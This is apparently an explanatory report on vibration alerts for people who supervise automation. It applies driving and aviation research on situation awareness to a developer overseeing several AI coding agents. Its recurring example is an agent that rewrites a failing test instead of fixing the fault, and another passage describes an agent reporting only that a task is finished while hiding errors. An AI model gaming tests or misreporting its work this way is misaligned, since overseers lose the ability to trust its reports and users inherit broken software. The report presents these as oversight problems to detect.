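# Tactile Alerts for Human Supervisors of AI Agents: What Research on Automated Driving Shows

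## What supervising an automated system involves

Supervising an automated system means being responsible for work that a machine does. The supervisor starts the machine, monitors it to some extent, and steps in when it fails or reaches its limits. Pilots have long worked this way. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, describe the same shift from direct control to monitoring among people who oversee self-driving vehicles and drones. Supervisors who are looking at or listening to something else may miss the moment when they need to step in, so researchers have tried using vibration on the skin to alert them, often in automated cars.

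The BMW 7 Series has an option called Personal Pilot L3, which steers, brakes and keeps its distance at up to 60 km/h, for example in slow traffic on a German motorway. In BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, the company invited drivers to edit e-mails or stream videos while the system is on. Even a driver halfway through a long e-mail must be ready to drive again at any time, because the traffic may require it or the suitable stretch of road may end. The car gives visual and acoustic signals when that happens, and if the driver does not respond, it comes to a controlled stop.

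Suppose a software developer has four AI agents working on the same program. One is fixing the login page, another is cleaning up old code, and two are adding features. The developer is writing a design document and checks on the agents occasionally. The agent working on the login page has run into a failing test and has started rewriting the test instead of fixing the fault.

Neither the driver of an automated car nor the supervisor of an AI agent is doing the work, but both may have to answer for it if it goes wrong. How much can they know about the system while they attend to something else, and what could draw their attention back in time to intervene?

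BMW introduced its Level 3 option in 2024 but planned to drop it in April 2026 because it was expensive and worked in few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Mercedes-Benz had just paused a similar system, and both companies returned to systems that require the driver to watch the road. General Motors, by contrast, plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026). China conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025. From July 2027, a national standard there will require such cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to 蔺's *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (2026).

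### Situation awareness

What both people stand to lose is situation awareness. The usual definition, from 1988, is that of the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, divided it into three levels:

- Level 1 is perceiving what is going on. The driver sees brake lights ahead and a flashing sign over the left lane. The developer sees that an agent has edited a test file.
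- Level 2 is understanding it. The driver realises that the lane is closing for roadworks, which the car cannot handle. The developer realises that the agent changed the test because its repair had not worked.
- Level 3 is anticipating what comes next. The driver expects to have the wheel back within a minute. The developer expects the program to pass its tests tonight and lock users out tomorrow.

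For a supervisor, the situation includes both the machine and its surroundings. Endsley's list of what pilots need to know includes flight modes, settings and the effects of degraded equipment, along with weather and terrain. The machine's part of the situation, called "system state" here, is what the automated system is doing, why, and whether it is within its limits.

A person can have one level without the next. Endsley's main example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their map, so they entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice. The aircraft kept descending while they spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened and then turned back. They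 knew their altitude, but Endsley found no sign that they knew how close the terrain was. A ground-proximity alarm sounded shortly before the aircraft hit a mountain.

Endsley classed the minutes of puzzlement as a loss of level 2. According to Endsley, crews in this position typically ask "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" A developer who has just come back to an agent's window might well ask the same questions. This is part of the wider out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been supervising automation are less able to notice that it has failed and take over. The causes include waning vigilance and missing feedback.

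It is harder to say how often this leads to accidents. Endsley reviewed major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 and judged poor situation awareness a major cause in 88% of those associated with human error. That figure may be too high, because a reviewer who knows that an aircraft crashed can easily conclude that the crew missed something. Experiments need a measure of situation awareness that does not depend on the outcome.

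### Testing knowledge and asking for opinions

One such measure is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter stops a simulation partway through, hides the displays and asks factual questions, such as "Is there a car behind you?", "Why did your car slow down?" and "Will it have to change lanes?" The answers are right or wrong, and the experimenter can score each level separately. The method isn't specific to driving, so someone could freeze the developer's screen and ask which agent last edited the login page, whether its tests had passed, and which two agents were about to change the same file.

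SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. They rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The usual overall score is:

Situation awareness = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

A driver who reports the same understanding on two trips but finds the second less demanding gets a higher SART awareness score on the second. Wang and colleagues cite a study of control room operators in which the demand and supply ratings went together with workload ratings, but the understanding ratings did not. Part of a SART score may therefore reflect how hard the work felt.

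The two methods also differ in that SAGAT tests what people know, while SART records how they rate their own awareness. In a direct comparison that Wang and colleagues describe, SAGAT captured how accurate people's knowledge was, and SART was more closely tied to their confidence. A supervisor can be confident and wrong. For example, a developer who reads that all tests have passed, and does not know that an agent rewrote one of them, would sincerely give a high rating. An experiment that finds better awareness on SART alone is therefore weaker evidence that people knew more.

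SAGAT also has drawbacks. It covers only what the experimenter thought to ask, and its pauses interrupt the task. Wang and colleagues regard such pauses as impractical in brief trials and used SART.

### Driving automation and the take-over request

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the six levels that carmakers and researchers use to describe automated cars, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). These levels are unrelated to Endsley's three. At Levels 1 and 2, the car steers, controls its speed, or does both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the car's mistakes. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all of the driving within certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away. A person must still be available to take over, because the system cannot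 handle every failure or situation on its own. At Levels 4 and 5, the car can bring itself to a safe stop without a person's help.

Level 3 is therefore the level that depends on a take-over request, a signal from the car telling the driver to resume control. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene", and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, as summarised by MarkLines, calls it a "transition demand". In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis on vibration cues for drivers, Pandey (2021) gives hardware and software errors, bad weather and a deer on the road as typical causes. In one of SAE International's examples, a car that drives itself through traffic jams reaches a crash scene and issues a request, and the driver takes over to steer around the crash.

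The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. In that time the driver has to stop reading, look up, find out what is happening and act on it, which means rebuilding all three levels of situation awareness from very little. The UN regulation helps by requiring the car to suspend e-mail, video and anything else unrelated to driving on its built-in displays as soon as it issues the request, but this doesn't affect phones or books.

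A driver using a Level 3 feature has no obligation to monitor the road or the feature but must be available to resume driving, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association. SAE International calls this state receptivity and compares it to becoming aware of a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm. A receptive driver will respond to a request to resume driving, and also to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre, which the driver can feel because the car pulls to one side. SAE International does not expect the same driver to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

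For that reason, SAE International uses the verb "supervise" only for Levels 1 and 2. This report defines a supervisor more broadly, as anyone who is responsible for an automated system but does not carry out its work, including the driver with the e-mail.

### AI agents and sporadic review

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human input. For example, a coding agent asked to build a working login page may search the program's files, edit several of them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again many times before it reports back. Under sporadic review, the supervisor checks this work only occasionally, perhaps when the agent asks a question, when it finishes, or when the supervisor has time between meetings.

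No SAE level quite fits this arrangement. The developer looks away as freely as a Level 3 driver, and often for longer. But a Level 3 car monitors its own driving and, by definition, alerts the driver when it needs help. An agent may stop and ask for help, but it may also continue with a bad idea, as the one rewriting the test did. A developer who is responsible for the result therefore still has to catch mistakes that the machine does not report, as a Level 2 driver does, while watching it as little as a Level 3 driver would.

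An agent that stops to ask more closely resembles a driverless car with a remote assistant, which SAE International describes as a person at a distance who advises the car when it cannot proceed. In one example, the car stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through its cameras and sees that the object is an empty bag. Like the stopped car, an agent that needs permission to delete a file can wait for an answer, whereas a Level 3 car in moving traffic can wait only seconds. But the developer has four machines to tell apart, so a signal that one of them needs help is of limited use if it does not identify which.

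### Alerts and status cues

Vibration could help the driver or the developer in two ways. A tactile alert is a vibration on the skin that signals an event needing attention. The driver might feel a strong buzz in the seat with a take-over request, and the developer a buzz at the wrist when an agent asks to delete a database. A tactile status cue reports the system's state without requiring the person to stop other work. The driver might feel a soft pulse that quickens as the car nears the end of the stretch of road it can handle, and the developer a faint rhythm that falters when an agent stops making progress.

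Alerts and status cues need different evidence. An alert has worked if the driver stops reading e-mail and looks up, so researchers can time the reaction. A status cue has worked if the driver keeps reading and could still explain what the car is doing. Reaction times can't show this, so researchers need SAGAT-style questions and a check that the reading did not suffer. A signal that works as an alert may still fail as a status cue, since a person may react to a buzz within a second without knowing what it was about.

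A driver might also mistake a status cue for a take-over request. To reduce that risk, Pandey used vibration alone for the status cue, reasoning that take-over requests are likely to combine several senses and that drivers would therefore be less likely to confuse the two. The argument is sensible, but it would not apply to a car that also made its take-over requests by vibration alone.

Many of the studies call their signals "haptic", which is broader than "tactile" as used here because it also covers forces that a person feels through a control. Pandey describes experiments in which the accelerator pedal gave drivers continuous feedback about their distance from the car in front, and others in which forces on the steering wheel helped them keep their lane through a bend. Pedal feedback works only when the person's foot is on the pedal, so it can't reach most drivers who are reading, or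 any developer. Vibration, the subject here, needs only something that touches the skin, such as a seat, a vest or a wristband.

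## Why people lose track of systems they supervise

A person who steers by hand sees the road, turns the wheel, feels the car respond and corrects. Engineers call this a control loop, and someone who supervises automation is no longer part of it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) attributed the trouble people have when automation fails to a loss of skill at the task and a loss of situation awareness. They traced the loss of awareness to complacency and lapses of vigilance, changes in the feedback people receive, and a shift from actively working on a problem to passively watching a machine work on it. A remedy for one of these causes might not help with the others.

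### Vigilance and complacency

Vigilance means continuing to pay attention when very little happens. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep this up for only about half an hour. People therefore can't do a monitor's basic job of watching for rare faults, so Bainbridge thought an automatic alarm had to do it. Making operators log readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

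A complacent person could pay attention but sees no need to. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, quotes a definition from the US incident-reporting system for pilots: self-satisfaction that can lead to non-vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The review also describes an experiment in which pilots could use an automated aid to classify characters on a screen. A third of them kept using the aid the whole time it was failing.

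Supervisors may also be busy with other tasks. Gawron reports an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which the most common error of awareness was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Incident reports leave out lapses that nobody noticed, so the true proportions could be different. Gawron's example of distraction is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami in 1972. The crew were trying to find out whether the nose wheel was down and did not realise that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. A chime sounded as the aircraft began to drift down, but no one responded.

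Better automation can make these problems worse. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, describes an automation conundrum: as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. In Endsley's figures for automated cars tested in California in 2017, Mercedes-Benz's cars averaged 4.5 miles between disengagements, the points at which the automation stopped driving and a person took over. Waymo's averaged 5,596 miles. The person in the Mercedes had a reason to watch the road and got some practice at taking over every few minutes. An ordinary driver would need months to cover 5,596 miles, and it's hard to see how anyone could stay alert for that long.

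### Feedback that automation hides

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in an engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have had to work harder and harder to keep the aircraft straight, and would probably have wondered why.

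Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that no trend shows up until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should watch for unusual changes and fail obviously. A coding agent can hide trouble in much the same way if it works around an error several times and then reports only that the task is finished.

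An alarm can replace some of the missing feedback, but it is automation too. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 tried to take off from Detroit without setting the flaps and slats, which give the wings enough lift at low speed. The aircraft's system for warning of this mistake failed, and according to Kaber and Endsley, the crew relied on the warning and did not check the settings themselves. All but one of the people on board died. Four years earlier, Bainbridge had warned that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively after seeing it work well for a long time, and had asked who would notice when the alarm system broke down.

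### Watching instead of doing

People can watch the display and still understand less than if they had done the work. Endsley and Kiris studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. In one condition, people made every decision alone. In the others, the system recommended an option, acted once the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided everything (full automation). Then the system failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

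People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the automation failed than those who had worked manually, and had lower situation awareness. They still perceived the basic information (level 1) but understood less well what it meant for the task (level 2). Poor vigilance does not explain this very well, because it should have impaired their perception too. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

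In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew suggest why people might lose track of systems they supervise. In their account, people have to construct their awareness of a situation, which takes mental effort that competes with the task in hand. Someone choosing the next route has to make some of that effort, but someone watching a program choose can skip it, and nothing goes wrong until the program fails.

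Kaber and Endsley therefore looked for ways to share the work between person and computer that would keep the person involved. They divided control into four jobs: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They then defined ten levels of automation by assigning each job to the person, the computer or both. These levels are unrelated to SAE's levels for cars.

Thirty university students tried these out in a simulation. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned rewards for eliminating them and received penalties for any that reached it. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed control back three times for a minute each, as if it had failed. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation at random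 moments and asked SAGAT questions. The table gives results for five of the ten levels.

| Level of automation | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes missed |
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | Many more boxes dealt with than under manual control |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Many more boxes dealt with than under manual control, but slow recovery after a failure |
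| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed; better understanding; slow recovery after a failure |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding |

The results for understanding go against those of Endsley and Kiris. Students understood the situation better when the computer selected the options or helped to select them, while perception and anticipation did not differ significantly. Kaber and Endsley attribute the better understanding to lower workload, since students with less to do had more time to look at the screen. That seems plausible for a task with too many boxes. The trials were also short and the failures frequent, so the students had little chance to become complacent. Thirty people is also a small sample for comparing ten levels.

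Automated decision making was associated with better understanding in the trials that measured awareness, but with slow recovery in the trials that simulated failure. Kaber and Endsley found that recovery was worst at the levels where students queued boxes for the computer in advance, and suggested that the students were thinking about future boxes and ignoring the failure in front of them. A supervisor may therefore do well on a SAGAT test and still be slow to step in. A developer who queues many jobs for several agents is working in a similar way to these students.

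### Loss of skill

Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new setting smoothly and in only a few actions, while an inexperienced operator tends to overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Worse, operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process and controlling it takes more skill than normal.

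Supervisors' knowledge of a system also fades, because people recall things less easily when they rarely use them. Bainbridge thought that people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens. She was concerned that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators relying on skills that their successors would never acquire.

Someone who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor called back by an alarm has no such time, and must act on very little information if the process is fast. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice, and suggested that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would otherwise get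 the least practice. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### How the cost grows with automation

Individual experiments disagree, as the two on understanding do. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to look for an overall pattern. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

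The costs were most likely to appear when automation crossed the boundary from helping people analyse information to helping them select what to do. A program that highlights a suspicious test result helps with analysis, whereas an agent that decides how to respond to the result is well past that boundary. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) applies the finding to AI agents and concludes that keeping a person nominally in the loop does not amount to human oversight.

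The pattern is less certain in professional work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. Trained operators working in crews may well have ways of keeping track of a system that students at a screen do not, and a lone driver or developer probably has fewer of them than a crew does.

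### Out of the loop in a car

Researchers on automated driving used "out of the loop" in several senses until *The "Out-of-the-Loop" Concept in Automated Driving* (Merat et al., 2019) proposed a definition based on physical control and monitoring. A driver who physically controls the car and monitors the driving situation is in the loop. A driver who monitors the situation while the car drives itself is "on the loop". A driver who does not monitor the situation is out of the loop, whether or not they are physically controlling the car.

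So the BMW driver who is editing an e-mail is out of the loop, and so is someone who steers by hand while reading a phone. A Level 2 driver who supervises the car properly is on the loop. The definition is easy to apply because it depends on what drivers do, but we can learn little from it about what they understand. Endsley and Kiris found that people can watch a machine and still lose track of what its actions mean.

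De Winter and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence on drivers' awareness in *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Highly Automated Driving on Workload and Situation Awareness*. On a scale from 0 to 100%, drivers rated their workload at 43.5% on average when driving manually and 22.7% when the car both steered and controlled its speed. They also completed 2.61 times as many tasks on an in-car display with this automation as when driving manually.

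Automation's effect on drivers' awareness depended on how they used their spare attention. Their awareness could be better than in manual driving when they were motivated or instructed to look for things around the car, and was worse when they did something unrelated to driving. This fits Kaber and Endsley's explanation that automation helped people in their study understand the situation by giving them time to look. But conditional automation appeals to drivers because it lets them do something else, so it will probably make their awareness worse.

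### Does situation awareness explain anything?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) objected to explaining accidents by complacency or a loss of situation awareness. They argued that these terms relabel what happened without breaking it down into anything more specific. Suppose investigators infer from a crash into a mountain that the crew had lost situation awareness, and then cite that loss as the cause of the crash. The explanation is circular, and no evidence could count against it.

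In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley distinguishes situation awareness, a person's internal picture of the current state of things, from the processes that produce it, such as attention, perception and memory. Those processes can explain why the picture is poor, and the quality of the picture can help explain a bad decision. An experimenter can also use SAGAT to test the picture before anyone knows how the task will turn out.

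The objection seems right about many accident investigations, including reviews like the one behind Endsley's 88% figure. It applies less to experiments that measure awareness and performance separately. Kaber and Endsley expected that removing people from control would reduce their awareness, but found the opposite at several levels of automation, so predictions based on the concept can at least be proved wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel are still right that an explanation should not end with "the supervisor lost awareness". Anyone designing a remedy needs to know whether the supervisor was distracted, lacked a signal, or saw everything and did not think about it.

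The term "situation awareness" also seems more popular with designers than with the people they design for. In interviews for *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, four of nine designers brought it up unprompted, while the ships' navigators did not use the idea.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since applied Bainbridge's argument to their own field. They suggest that the field's usual solutions, such as training, procedures and more automation, can be ironies, in the sense that they make the problem bigger. A vibration alert is also a form of automation, so it could do the same.

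### Which causes could a vibration act on?

Vibration could help most directly with lapses of vigilance. If a machine can detect when it needs help, the supervisor doesn't have to spend hours watching for trouble, and a buzz on the skin might alert someone too absorbed to notice a chime. But vibration wouldn't help with faults the machine fails to detect, and it could make people more complacent, since a driver who trusts the seat to buzz has less reason to look up. The crew at Detroit trusted a warning in the same way. Adding more alerts might not help either, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, as Bainbridge pointed out.

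A tactile status cue is better suited to the problem of missing feedback. In the 747, a vibration that grew stronger as the autopilot worked harder to hold its course could have warned the pilot well before the aircraft stalled. A similar vibration could alert a developer when an agent keeps retrying a failed step. In both cases, someone has to decide in advance what to measure and make sure people learn what the vibration means.

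Even clear feedback may not improve awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies in which people received extra information about what an automated system was doing or why. Nine measured situation awareness, of which some found an improvement and others found no effect. In one that found an improvement, nuclear control room operators received explicit spoken and visual information about the automation's activities. A vibration can carry far less information than a spoken explanation, so it would be optimistic to expect it to improve awareness more.

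It is harder to see how vibration could restore active processing. The people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment could see the information they needed, but they understood it less well when the expert system made the decisions. A steady pulse on the wrist would give supervisors one more thing to observe. To make them think, the designer would probably have to give them something to decide, for example by having the agent ask which of two repairs to try. A buzz could alert them to the question, but it would mainly be having to answer it that made them think.

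A tactile alert can't replace lost skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes developers who have become so distant from the code they review that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults. If an agent's work on a login page goes wrong, a vibration might bring such a developer back to the right window within seconds, but they would still have to learn how the login code works before they could fix it.

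## Why touch might serve as a separate channel

A developer reading a report has to look away to read a message from an agent. A buzz at the wrist lets the developer keep looking at the report, and it doesn't interrupt a phone call either. Researchers who recommend tactile signals usually go further and argue that a buzz competes less for attention. Pandey, for example, expected vibration to suit drivers who were busy with something else, because the other activity would probably be using their eyes and ears. The argument comes from multiple resource theory.

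### Four ways in which tasks compete

The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens compared the results of more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. He explains in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008) that people managed better when the two tasks used different mental processes. Sometimes making one task harder did not affect the other at all. This is difficult to explain if both tasks draw on one general pool of mental effort, which is how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had described attention in 1973. With a single pool, two tasks would interfere whenever they needed more effort than a person had, whether a message arrived by eye, ear or skin.

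Wickens proposed that people have several resources, each of them limited. According to the theory, two tasks interfere less when they differ along any of these dimensions:

- Processing stage. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action. A developer can listen to a colleague while typing a sentence that is already composed, but not so easily while composing one.
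- Code. Words use different resources from positions and movements. Reading is verbal, while steering or following a dot across a map is spatial.
- Sense. Hearing uses different resources from vision. This dimension applies only to perception.
- Visual channel. Focal vision picks out fine detail, such as the letters on a page. Ambient vision takes in orientation and movement across the whole visual field, which is why drivers can glance down at a screen and still keep the car in its lane.

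Wickens also gives a simple score for how much two tasks will interfere. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and each dimension on which the tasks overlap adds 1, so the total can range from 0 to 8. Suppose the developer finds both the report and the agent's messages easy. A text banner overlaps with the report on all four dimensions, so it scores 6. The same message in speech overlaps only in stage and code, so it scores 4. If touch counts as a separate sense, a vibration would score 3, or 4 if the developer has to put its meaning into words.

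### Adding touch to the theory

The original theory, as Wickens described it in 2002 in *Multiple resources and performance prediction*, covers hearing and vision but not touch. In 2008 he listed touch among the challenges for the future, as a possible addition to the theory's senses, and cited work by David Boles and colleagues. Boles had proposed a rival scheme with 17 separate resources, 14 of them perceptual.

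Touch seems to meet the two criteria that Wickens used for choosing the dimensions. The first was that each division should have a parallel in the anatomy of the brain, and the brain has an area that deals mainly with touch, as it has for vision and hearing. The second was that each division should match a decision that a designer can make, such as whether to use text or speech, and whether to use vibration is also such a decision. But meeting these criteria only makes touch a reasonable candidate. Experiments in which people look and listen can't establish that feeling a vibration draws on a separate resource.

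Castle (2007), in a thesis on cockpit displays, extended the theory to touch because pilots' eyes were nearly overloaded while their sense of touch was relatively idle. Castle inferred from the theory that tactile displays would not interfere with visual or auditory ones. Castle also noted that this prediction depends on the brain processing each sense separately before combining them, whereas more recent findings in neuroscience suggest that the two kinds of processing are much less distinct.

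The prediction is also stronger than anything Wickens proposed. In the 2008 paper, Wickens warned that using different resources does not guarantee that people can do two tasks together perfectly. Someone who looks at one thing while listening to another is still perceiving both, and the two compete for some of the same perceptual resources. The theory is apparently easy to misread, since Wickens presented a paper to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in 2024 on misconceptions in interpreting the data.

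### A worked example

Wickens's 2002 paper includes a more detailed calculation. Horrey and Wickens, in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness* (2003), adapted it to predict how much an in-car device would interfere with driving. It has four steps:

1. Rate how much each task demands of each resource. A resource that the task does not use gets 0, one that it uses gets 1, and one that it uses heavily gets 2 or more.
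2. Add up the ratings for both tasks to get the total demand.
3. Take every pair of resources that consists of one from each task, look up how much the two conflict, and add up these values. They run from 0, when people can share the resources perfectly, to 1, when they can't share them at all, as when someone has to say two things at once. The default is 0.2, because doing two things together usually has some cost.
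4. Rescale the demand and conflict totals so that each runs from 0 for the easiest combination in the comparison to 1 for the hardest, then add them together.

Suppose the developer is reading the report when an agent's status changes to "stuck on a failing test". The status could arrive as a text banner, speech, or a vibration pattern the developer has learned. Reading the report requires focal vision and verbal thought, and we can rate the demand on each at 1. Taking in the status adds a demand of 1 on the sense that receives it and 1 on verbal thought. The total demand is 4 in all three cases, so only the conflict between the two tasks differs.

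| What competes | Text banner | Speech | Vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the report and perceiving the status | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 (assumed) |
| Seeing the report and understanding the status | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Understanding the report and perceiving the status | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 (assumed) |
| Understanding the report and understanding the status | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total conflict | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

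All but two of the values come from Horrey and Wickens's version of the 2002 table. The two values for touch are assumed, because that table does not include touch. They are the table's lowest value for two different senses (0.4) and its lowest for perceiving one thing while thinking about another (0.5).

Vibration scores best, but only by a small margin. Even if its conflict with the report were only the default 0.2 for both seeing and understanding, its total would still be 1.7. In every column, understanding the status adds 1.3 to the total, and switching to another sense does not reduce that amount.

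In the published values, verbal thought conflicts at 0.7 with hearing speech but only at 0.5 with focal vision. This looks odd, because reading presumably involves words as much as listening does. Using 0.7 for reading gives totals of 3.0 for the banner, 2.6 for speech and 2.4 for vibration, so the order doesn't change.

A difficult vibration code could change it. Suppose the developer has to think hard about what the pattern means, which raises the demand on verbal thought from 1 to 2. The total demand for vibration rises to 5, while the others stay at 4. After rescaling, vibration scores 0 for conflict and 1 for demand, and the banner scores 1 for conflict and 0 for demand, so they tie at 1. Speech comes out best at 0.5. With only three options, rescaling turns small differences into large ones, so we shouldn't put much weight on the exact scores. Still, a signal can easily lose the benefit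 of using a free sense if people struggle to interpret it.

Vibration has a larger relative advantage when the alert is simple. A buzz that means only "check the agents" requires almost no understanding, so we can leave out the two rows about understanding the status. That leaves 0.9 for the vibration and 1.3 for a flashing banner. The difference is still 0.4, but it is now a much larger share of the total. However, the developer has to stop reading to find out what happened, and the calculation doesn't include that interruption.

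### How well the calculation predicts performance

Horrey and Wickens tested their version with 25 people in a driving simulator. The participants read back phone numbers of 4, 7 or 10 digits while driving on city streets, straight country roads and winding ones. The numbers appeared just below the horizon or down by the console, or came through the car's speakers. The researchers compared the predicted interference with how much worse people did when doing both tasks than when doing only one.

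The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in how much driving delayed people's responses to the phone numbers. They accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the numbers delayed people's reactions to road hazards. But hazards were rare, and this figure is based on only three data points, which a line can easily fit closely.

For lane keeping, the predictions accounted for only 2%. Horrey and Wickens concluded that the drivers had prioritized steering at the expense of the other tasks. The calculation can estimate how much two tasks will interfere but not which will get worse, because that depends on which one the person prioritizes. A developer with a deadline might keep reading a report and miss what the agent's signal meant, while another might attend to every signal and take in very little of the report.

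*A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR* (El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach again with 39 people who did a visual tracking task and a digit task in virtual reality. The model fitted the results better when it included conflict between resources as well as demand, and better still when the researchers added a penalty for the visual distance between the tasks. A banner on a second monitor would therefore probably interfere more with the developer's work than one beside the report. A vibration doesn't add this interference, because nobody has to look at it.

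These results support the idea that tasks interfere more when they need the same resources, but they don't establish what the values for touch should be. Horrey and Wickens also noted that choosing the ratings takes some expertise, and that the results they produce are useful only for comparing options. A designer could use them to choose between a banner and a vibration, but not to decide whether a developer can safely supervise four agents while reading.

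### Why understanding still competes

The 1.3 appears in every column because Wickens's model separates the senses only in perception. Once the developer is working out what a signal means, it no longer matters whether it came through the eyes, the ears or the skin, because the developer has two things to think about and both need the same central resources.

Psychologists describe this shared part in different ways. *Sensory modality and information domain contribute jointly to dual-task interference* explains that, in some versions of multiple resource theory, every task draws on a general pool of attention as well as its own specialised ones. In the bottleneck theory that Wickens associates with Harold Pashler, people can essentially choose only one response at a time. On either account, a developer deciding what to do about an agent has less capacity for other decisions, however the message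 arrived.

The three levels of situation awareness make different demands. A free sense should help most with perceiving that something has changed (level 1), because understanding the change and anticipating what it will lead to (levels 2 and 3) are central work. Multiple resource theory therefore gives more reason to expect that a buzz will get the developer's attention than that a stream of vibrations will keep the developer aware of what four agents are doing. A status cue would have to be so familiar that interpreting it took almost no thought.

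Multiple resource theory is also of little use for a supervisor who isn't busy. Wickens regards it as fully relevant only when people are overloaded, and a driver staring at an empty motorway or a developer waiting for an agent to finish has capacity to spare. A vibration might still help if their attention has drifted, but the theory wouldn't explain why.

Some interference has nothing to do with resources. Wickens gives the example of perceiving digits while remembering others, which is difficult because people mix them up. If three pulses mean that three tests have failed, the developer reading a report full of test results could confuse that count with the numbers on the page, even though it arrived through the skin. Interruptions can also pull people away from a task they ought to continue. Wickens lists this as one way people divide their attention badly, along with becoming so absorbed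 in one thing that they neglect the rest.

### Are the senses really separate?

Even for hearing and vision, the evidence for separate resources is mixed. *Auditory Stimulus Detection Partially Depends on Visuospatial Attentional Resources* describes an experiment in which people followed several moving objects on a screen while trying to detect visual signals or sounds. Looking for visual signals made their tracking worse but listening for sounds did not, which fits Wickens's theory. However, tracking made both the visual signals and the sounds harder to detect.

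If touch works the same way, a vibration might not interfere with the developer's reading and still be easy to miss. Designers can try to compensate by making it stronger, but a signal strong enough for someone absorbed in a difficult task might annoy the same person an hour later.

*Audition and vision share spatial attentional resources* gives stronger evidence against the idea that each sense has its own supply of attention. People again tracked moving objects, but now they also had to say where a signal came from. The two tasks interfered with each other about equally whether people saw or heard the signals, which suggests that locating things draws on a single pool of attention.

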